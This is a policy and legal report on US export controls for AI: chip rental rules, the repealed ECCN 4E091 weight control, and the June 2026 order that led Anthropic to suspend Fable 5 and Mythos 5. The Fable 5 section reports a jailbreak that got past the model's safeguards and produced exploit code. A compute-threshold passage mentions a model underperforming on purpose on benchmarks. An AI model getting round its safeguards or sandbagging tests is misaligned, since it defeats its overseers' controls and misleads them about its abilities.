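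Amazon would need a license to supply new chips to its own data center in Singapore if it planned to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese developer, but it could rent the same developer 1,000 H100s in Virginia without one. The rule may push some Chinese customers toward American data centers. The US government might prefer them there, since it can demand records from the cloud company and order it to cut off a customer. But while the proposed customer checks are not in force, the government may not know which customers to ask about.

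The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that the bill would bring some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States under export controls. It would also give BIS's foreign rule a stronger legal basis. An opponent of § 744.24 could argue that Congress would not be considering a new law if BIS already had the necessary power. BIS can respond that the bill concerns access to chips, while § 744.24 concerns their shipment and end use, which the agency has long regulated.

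### The dispute over past deployments

In the November rule, BIS also took positions on whether earlier data center arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If a shipment needed a license and didn't have one, the seller could face a penalty years later. Under General Prohibition 10, someone who knew of the violation could also break the law by servicing or using the chips.

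The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, which already required a license to ship advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" Country Group D:5 or Macau. Whether some deployments needed a license before November 2026 may depend on whether "for" covers chips that an Indonesian company buys to fill a Chinese customer's order, or only chips that the Chinese company itself buys or receives.

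Wiley supports the narrower view, writing that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access. Operators can also note that BIS had said publicly since 2009 that cloud services were outside the EAR. That is a strong defense for a cloud company with many customers, some of them Chinese. It is weaker for a company that sold chips knowing that a single Chinese developer would use all of them, because the 2009 opinion addressed the cloud service, not the earlier sale of the hardware.

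### Responses to the rule

Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, about four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers.

The decision to have the Treasury Department and the National Security Council write the rule also drew criticism. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has to interpret the rule and decide most applications, so operators may find it harder to get reliable answers about terms that other agencies chose.

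John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." BIS applies a presumption of denial to sales of Blackwell chips to China. But a Chinese company can still rent 333 B200s at a foreign data center without triggering the new control, and BIS may license larger rentals.

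## The control on model weights, ECCN 4E091

BIS created ECCN 4E091, the Commerce Control List entry for AI model weights, in January 2025. It never enforced the control and removed it on November 19, 2026. ECCN 4E091 remains the only general export control the US government has written for model weights, and anyone drafting a new one would face the same problems of definition.

The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Until the formal repeal, companies had to make what Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

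BIS wanted to control weights because whoever holds them no longer needs the developer to run the model. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off a customer. Just Security explains that an adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

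The entry covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that "parameters" meant any value the model learned during training. "Operations" included the calculations in pretraining, the long first stage on general data, and in any later training, including fine-tuning on narrower data, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by doing part of the work as fine-tuning.

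Developers can estimate the number of operations for a language model with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

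6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is 38 percent of the threshold, so the entry would not have covered the model even if Meta had kept the weights secret. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those count in the formula.

| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
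|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 500% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 7% |

The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's estimate, and the others come from the formula. Grok 4 is the only one of the four above the threshold. Zhipu's GLM-5 came out more than a year and a half after Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a fifth of the computation to train.

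A developer would need about 29,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. Few companies could afford such a training run in early 2025, and BIS meant the entry to cover only the most advanced models.

### Published models and the moving threshold

BIS (2025) limited the control to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. This was in line with the EAR's general exclusion for published information. If Meta had used 10²⁷ operations to train a model and then posted the weights for anyone to download, it would not have needed a license.

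*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's reason, which was that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a license ["currently outweigh the risks posed by those models"]. The word "currently" left BIS room to revise that judgment later.

Controlling a closed model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one. Because the entry excluded published models, BIS let the threshold rise as those models improved. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), compares a closed model with the most advanced published one, using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the published model.

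If a company had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would have risen to that number. The developer of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could then have exported it without a license. Developers could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS to confirm the result.

The adjustment raises the threshold only if the best published model takes a lot of computation to match. Suppose an efficient developer had published the world's best open model after using only 10²⁵ operations. Read literally, the provision would not have raised the threshold, because 10²⁵ is below the basic threshold. A company with a closed model trained on 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would still have needed a license to export it, even if it was worse than the open one. BIS could have avoided this by counting the operations that a less efficient developer would need, but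 the threshold would then have depended on a guess about that developer's methods.

BIS also had to decide what happened when a company improved a published model and kept the new version private. According to the National Law Review, the new version stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two limits:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations;
- 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

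If the most advanced open model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁵. A company could have added 4 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training and exported the result without a license, but adding 6 × 10²⁵ would have required one. The limit would have mattered less for a smaller starting model. A company that added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded the lower limit, but the total of 6.8 × 10²⁵ would still have been under the basic threshold.

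### Licenses, trusted companies and security conditions

The entry required a license to send covered weights to any country. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partner countries. For most of the world, this was stricter than the treatment of chips. The same rule gave Poland and India each an allocation of advanced chips but gave their companies no allocation of weights.

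Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could receive weights without a license under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). They could keep the weights in a third country such as Brazil, but not in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. The storage site had to meet security standards that the government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. The company had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, vet the people with access and run a program to detect insider threats.

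One condition required the company to limit how much data could leave through each interface, to guard against slow theft of the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months at the permitted rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, which can be copied in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second. A busy chatbot sends out more than that in ordinary text, so the API restriction would have applied to nearly any widely used model.

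BIS exempted deemed exports to the permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the partner countries. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a license, but might have needed one for a visiting researcher.

BIS also used the threshold to restrict what companies could do with chips. A buyer that received chips under the AIA exception had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside the trusted group for training covered models. The large data center operators that BIS approved as validated end users faced a similar restriction but could sell API access to finished models. Under the guidelines in AGORA, BIS would prohibit such access only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

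### Models trained abroad and on rented chips

A developer could have avoided the entry by training its model in another country, so BIS added a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l). Such rules normally cover goods made in a factory with American equipment, and this one applied the same approach to model weights produced in a data center. If a foreign data center produced covered weights using advanced chips or computers that were subject to the EAR, the weights were also subject to the EAR, regardless of their destination.

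An Indian company that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s in Mumbai would have needed a US license to send the weights to its own office in Singapore. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial because the company was headquartered in India. A French company that trained such a model in Norway could have used the AIA exception to send the weights to its Singapore office, provided it met the security conditions.

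WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that the rule covered weights that a company had only fine-tuned or quantized on such equipment. Quantizing means storing the weights with fewer bits so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Training on Chinese chips would not necessarily have avoided the rule either, because BIS later took the position that Huawei's Ascend chips are subject to the EAR and meet the limits in 3A090. On that view, the rule would have covered almost every closed frontier model in the world, although BIS had no practical way to enforce it inside China.

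Another gap involved foreign companies that trained models in the United States. Renting chips to them was not an export, but sending the finished weights to their home countries would have been one. BIS added a warning sign, red flag 28, to its guidance for sellers. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the red flag's main case as a US cloud provider training an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company.

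The cloud provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation. The National Law Review described this as something that might become a "vast expansion" of export controls into training services. The provider would have taken on legal risk for the customer's later export, even though the guidance did not prohibit the training itself.

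### Whether training computation was the right measure

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered the number of training operations a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Five days after BIS published the rule, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which was evidence against this. R1 matched or exceeded top closed models on benchmarks such as MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (National Security Policy Center, 2025). DeepSeek had built R1 from V3, whose training used about 3 percent of the threshold number of operations, and the additional training was small by comparison. The entry excludes open models such as R1, but it would not have covered a closed model trained in the same way either.

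The best defense of a threshold based on training computation is that computation is easy to count. A developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts and can confirm the total from its records afterwards. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can lower its score by choosing the test or making the model underperform. More computation also probably improves the model, so a company with DeepSeek's methods and 30 times its computing power would probably produce a better one. A computation threshold can therefore identify likely candidates for control among developers with similar methods, but any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as those methods improve.

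The entry also left out the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models can solve harder problems by producing long chains of intermediate steps, so the same weights can perform very differently depending on how long they run. The omission matters less for a control on weights than it might seem, because an adversary with the weights decides how long to run them. BIS would therefore have to judge a model by its best performance, which depends on the recipient's chips.

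In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. The entry counted the operations used to train the model being exported, but apparently not those used to train the model it learned from. A developer could have used a covered model to train a much smaller one and exported the smaller model without a license. A rival could also have collected a covered model's outputs through an API without obtaining its weights. The National Security Policy Center argued in July 2025 that distillation fell outside any licensing regime and urged policymakers to look into regulating transfers of weights.

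A control on weights could address only part of this problem. It would not stop a rival from querying a model, but the developer can watch for suspicious queries, slow them down or close the account, whereas a rival that has the weights can generate unlimited training data unnoticed. Distilled models also often lose some of the teacher's ability, especially on tasks that the training examples don't cover. So the control could still have protected something valuable, provided the weights stayed secret.

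### Files that copy for free

Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a one-terabyte portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than two hours. Customs inspections are therefore of little use against the smuggling of a stolen copy. A chip smuggler has to obtain and move every chip, whereas one stolen copy of a model can supply any number of data centers.

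BIS has controlled chip designs and other technical files for decades despite the same problem. License requirements for such files work mainly on companies that want to obey the law, and AI developers have a strong commercial reason to keep their weights secret. Most of the benefit of 4E091 would probably have come from the security conditions for storage abroad. But thieves would have ignored the license requirement, and the entry didn't require developers to meet a security standard merely for storing their weights in the United States.

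The control looked even odder because it excluded published weights. A developer that could not get a license for one customer in India could have posted the model for the whole world. Few companies with a $140 million model would give it away for that reason, but some publish their best models as a business strategy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

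Some critics want the government to restrict publication itself. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews would require a ban on open models that fail them. It also quotes the objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. A review before release could avoid that problem for American models, but it would not bind foreign developers. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released the open model GLM-5.2 the day after the US government restricted two American models in June 2026.

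A ban would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker because people can't read ideas in billions of numbers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

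### How unpublished weights are classified now

Since November 19, 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List has named AI model weights. The unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are therefore most naturally classified as EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations but not listed on the Commerce Control List.

That conclusion may not hold for every model. The list controls technology for developing and making many products, including advanced chips. If a company trained a model on secret chip designs and the model could reproduce them, sending the weights abroad might also release technology controlled under 3E001. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a related suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary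 to develop a controlled item.

How to classify weights under the EAR is also unsettled. The EAR defines software in terms of programs, which are sequences of instructions, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Weights fit neither definition neatly. BIS treated them as technology by placing 4E091 in product group E, which covers technology, but that entry has since been removed from the list.

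The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to weights is "probably a technology release", and Rozenshtein calls the weights the technology itself. But the essay also considers whether the exclusion for published software might apply to a commercial model. A developer could go further and compare weights to object code, because machines run them and people can't read them. However, an engineer can study and modify weights directly, which is much harder with most compiled programs.

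Whether weights count as technology or object code matters most for foreign staff in the United States. Suppose BIS required a license for a particular model, and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opened its weights. That is a deemed export to Canada if the weights are technology, but not if they are object code. For an EAR99 model without any special restriction, the engineer normally needs no license either way.

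### What still restricts sending weights abroad

Sending unpublished weights to another country is an export, whether the developer mails a drive or lets a foreign customer download the file. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. An export of EAR99 weights still needs a license in some cases, because several controls apply to all items subject to the EAR:

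- **Listed parties.** Most companies on the Entity List, including Zhipu, need a license to receive anything subject to the EAR.
- **Embargoed countries.** Cuba and North Korea, for example, face license requirements for most EAR99 items.
- **Prohibited uses.** An exporter needs a license if it knows that the recipient will use the model for weapons of mass destruction, for Chinese military intelligence or in an advanced chip plant in China.

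The table compares these rules with 4E091 for an American developer's closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that the model is EAR99 today and that no published model had raised the threshold above that number.

| Recipient | Under 4E091, if BIS had enforced it | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data center in Germany | No license, if the site met the security conditions | No license |
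| A bank in India | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| An unlisted AI company in China | License, with a presumption of denial | No license, unless the developer knows of a prohibited use |
| Zhipu | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Anyone, through a public website | No license | No license |

The third row is the most surprising because an American company generally needs no license to send an unlisted Chinese company a model trained on tens of thousands of H100s, though it needs one to send that company a single H100. Such weights currently stay out of China more because companies keep them secret for commercial reasons than because of the EAR.

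The removal of § 734.9(l) also took most foreign-trained weights outside US jurisdiction. If a company in Norway trains a model on H100s, the chips remain subject to the EAR, but the weights generally are not. The weights can still come under the EAR if the company stores them in the United States or builds them from controlled American technology.

BIS can restrict a particular model again without restoring the entry. It could give the weights a temporary classification in the series for new technologies, or send the developer an is-informed letter, as it did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

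## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use for defending computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for releasing such a model to the public. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep both versions from foreigners, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone.

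### From the letter to the withdrawal

The is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Its central requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, was that Anthropic have a license to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In the EAR, "foreign person" generally excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's office.

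Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that night. Its older models kept running. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search their software for links to the two models, because an internal tool or automated agent could send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without the employee knowing.

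Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes some sense, because Commerce could name every organization that would receive Mythos 5 but knew little about Fable 5's users.

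Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that his letter included commitments by Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

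### The dispute over the danger

The government's stated reasons for the order varied. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He did not mention a flaw in Fable 5.

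David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a more specific account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. InfoQ (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration hoped to see the model back in general release "as soon as possible" after a fix.

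Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close ties to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits the letter's language about diversion better than a jailbreak of the public model does, but Semafor's report relies on unnamed sources.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. In the demonstration, Fable 5 found some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. If so, Chinese intelligence would have had this particular ability even without access to Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open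 letter supporting the company.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and they address only part of the concern. They show that weaker models could reproduce the demonstration, but an official might worry more about what a better jailbreak would release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards keep ordinary users from abilities that Anthropic itself calls prodigious. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately blocked many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

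The government had helped test the safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

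The fix is hard to reconcile with the letter's stated reason. By June 30, users' nationalities and employers were no easier to check, except for Mythos 5's approved partners. Commerce presumably decided that better safeguards reduced what a foreign intelligence service could get from the model, even with an account.

### The two powers Commerce cited

The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and on § 744.22(b) of the EAR.

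Section 4817 concerns emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The section allows interim controls such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does. But in the text on FindLaw, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection requires a notice and comment period.

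Commerce could not have completed such a process for these two models in the three days after their release, so it would have to show that it had already identified a broader technology that included them. In 2018, BIS included AI in a long list of possible emerging technologies, but it was only asking for comments on which of them to control. Calling the control "interim" doesn't help, since the statute allows interim controls only on technology that the government has already identified.

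Four members of the House, two from each party, put this question to Lutnick in a letter on June 18. They also asked whether the government had tested rival models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because is-informed letters follow a different process from license applications (S&P Global, 2026). That is a reasonable answer for § 744.22(b), but it doesn't answer the question about § 4817, which has its own requirements.

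Section 744.22 covers a narrower subject but is easier to use. Paragraph (a) requires a license for "any item subject to the EAR" if the exporter knows that the item is for a military-intelligence use or user, according to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the countries covered include China, Russia, Burma, Venezuela and embargoed countries such as Cuba. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license even if the exporter lacks that knowledge, by telling it that specific exports pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users.

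### Whether the models are items under the EAR

The weights of both models are almost certainly subject to the EAR, since nearly everything in the United States is. But the letter refers only to the "Model" and doesn't specify whether that means the weights, the software that runs them or the service that customers use. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), considers this use of "Model" new, as ECCN 4E091 had covered weights rather than models.

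Mayer Brown also points out that "technology" under the EAR means information required to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter doesn't name such an item. (The EAR's definition lists "models" as a form that technology can take, but that word dates from 1996 or earlier.) This is a problem for the § 4817 ground, which covers only technology. It matters less for § 744.22(b), which covers any item, so Commerce could require a license to send the weights abroad without deciding whether they count as technology.

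Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 fell under the EAR's exclusion for published software, an argument the Harvard Law Review essay calls "plausible". But the exclusion covers material that people can obtain and pass on, and the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not get a copy of it. The argument is more useful as a reply to the government. If Commerce says that answering a user's question transfers the model, then Anthropic had been transferring it to the public since June 9, which looks much like publication. If answering a question doesn't transfer the model, the exclusion doesn't apply, but Anthropic also hadn't exported anything to its users.

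### Whether answering a question is an export

The government's case is weakest where it treats remote use of a model as an export. When a Fable 5 user in Toronto sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets back text, the weights stay on the servers. BIS's advisory opinions treating such use as a service, not an export, were still on its website when the letter went out.

To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also needs the deemed export rule, which applies to a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal something, so briefly seeing an item or having theoretical access to it doesn't necessarily release its technology. A Fable 5 user doesn't see the model's weights or design.

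The government's best reply is that distillation lets a rival reproduce some of a model's abilities from its answers alone, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay compares this to object code, from which a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code. The EAR nevertheless says that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation by a well-funded company works fairly well. Even so, the government's argument would apply much better to a customer who sends millions of suspicious queries than to one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

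Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, said the letter "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", because it required a license for exports and deemed exports, and using a chatbot may be neither. On that reading, Anthropic shut down a service it could legally have kept running. A cautious company would not have tested that reading with criminal penalties at stake and ninety minutes to decide. Commerce evidently read the letter differently, since on June 26 it gave permission to organizations that would use Mythos 5 without receiving its weights.

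The table compares the usual reading of the EAR with the broad reading on which Anthropic acted.

| Act | Usual reading | Broad reading of the June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Germany | Export | License |
| A Canadian engineer on a work visa opens the weights in San Francisco | Deemed export, if weights are technology | License |
| A lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a case | No export of the model | License |
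| An American on vacation in Paris does the same | No export of the model | License |
| A Canadian with a green card does the same in Boston | No export | No license |

The letter had a strong legal basis in the first row, and probably in the second. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. But he notes that a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users and would instead restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company needed to fix the safeguards.

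### Whether the answers are controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology. That would be another way for the controls to cover ordinary users, because an answer does leave the server and reach the user. Entry 4E001 on the Commerce Control List already covers technology for developing intrusion software, which defeats a computer's defenses. A detailed guide to building such software could fall under that entry whether a person or a model wrote it. The entry exempts information that people share to report or repair vulnerabilities, which would protect much of what security researchers ask a model to do.

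This theory avoids the problem of "release", but it supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's, one that would require a license for certain answers to certain people. The case summary for the lawyer in Toronto contains no controlled technology. To justify blocking that answer too, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the factual question the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter didn't mention individual answers, and that answers a model hasn't yet written are at most answers a user might get.

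In the narrower of Mayer Brown's two possible readings of the order, BIS was worried about the offensive abilities of two models and was not claiming authority over AI services in general. That reading would reassure most cloud companies, but sellers of AI tools that find software flaws would still have reason to worry.

### Whether a military-intelligence rule can cover every foreigner

Section 744.22 names particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for a risk from foreign intelligence services, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities, but says that using it for a worldwide requirement "is without precedent".

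The word "diversion" gives the government some basis for restricting exports beyond Russia. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account with a false name and a Canadian internet address, so a ban on users in Russia alone would be easy to evade. BIS made a similar argument when it extended its chip controls to countries from which buyers might send chips on to China, but it could explain why it chose those countries. It is much harder to explain why a specific export to a hospital in Denmark, or to a French employee in San Francisco, posed an unacceptable risk of reaching Russian intelligence.

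Nationality was also a poor guide to who could misuse the models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, notes that the order did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

### Other powers the government might have used

BIS could have started enforcing ECCN 4E091, but that would have affected every developer with a large enough closed model, and it would have controlled only the movement of weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used the temporary series of codes for new technologies, which would have let BIS publish the technical features that concerned it. Other developers could then have checked whether their own models had those features.

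A new ECCN would have addressed the complaint that the letter singled out one company, but not the main legal objection, which was that using a model over the internet is not an export. A classification determines whether an item needs a license when it is exported, not whether a given use counts as an export.

The Harvard Law Review essay also considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most Treasury sanctions. The act covers services as well as goods, and the Treasury has used it to restrict cloud services for Russia. But it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Export control law let the government act within hours by private letter, but it didn't clearly cover remote services.

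### The case for the order

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), she argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is the kind of civilian product with military uses they exist to control. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners powerful cyber abilities, the cautious course, in her view, was to stop the export and argue the technical details afterward.

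The argument from speed is a good one, because a hacker can use a new jailbreak the day it appears, while an ordinary rule takes months. An unnecessary suspension can also end within weeks, as this one did. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay that month. But Loveless assumes that using the model is a deemed export, which is the point most in doubt. She shows why the government might need this power much more convincingly than she shows that Congress has granted it.

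Critics suspected other motives. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that is-informed letters are common in the chip trade, but that none had been this broad. It adds that nobody had explained why Commerce chose Anthropic's models and not its competitors'. The quick settlement is some evidence that the order was not meant to cripple the company. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is otherwise very critical of the episode, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate".

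### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company had been building Fable 5 into its products and that its developers in Canada lost access to the model. Legion argued that no export classification covers using a model in the cloud and asked the court to cancel the order.

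Legion might have struggled even with a good argument about what counts as an export, because the limits on court review of Entity List decisions also apply to most other decisions under the Export Control Reform Act. The court never reached the question because Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge has approved or rejected the legal theory behind the order, so it remains available.

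### Licensing in practice

On June 2, ten days before the letter, the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. The relevant section says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

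Many commentators concluded that the government had created such a requirement anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, cites the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same view of the executive order by June 26.

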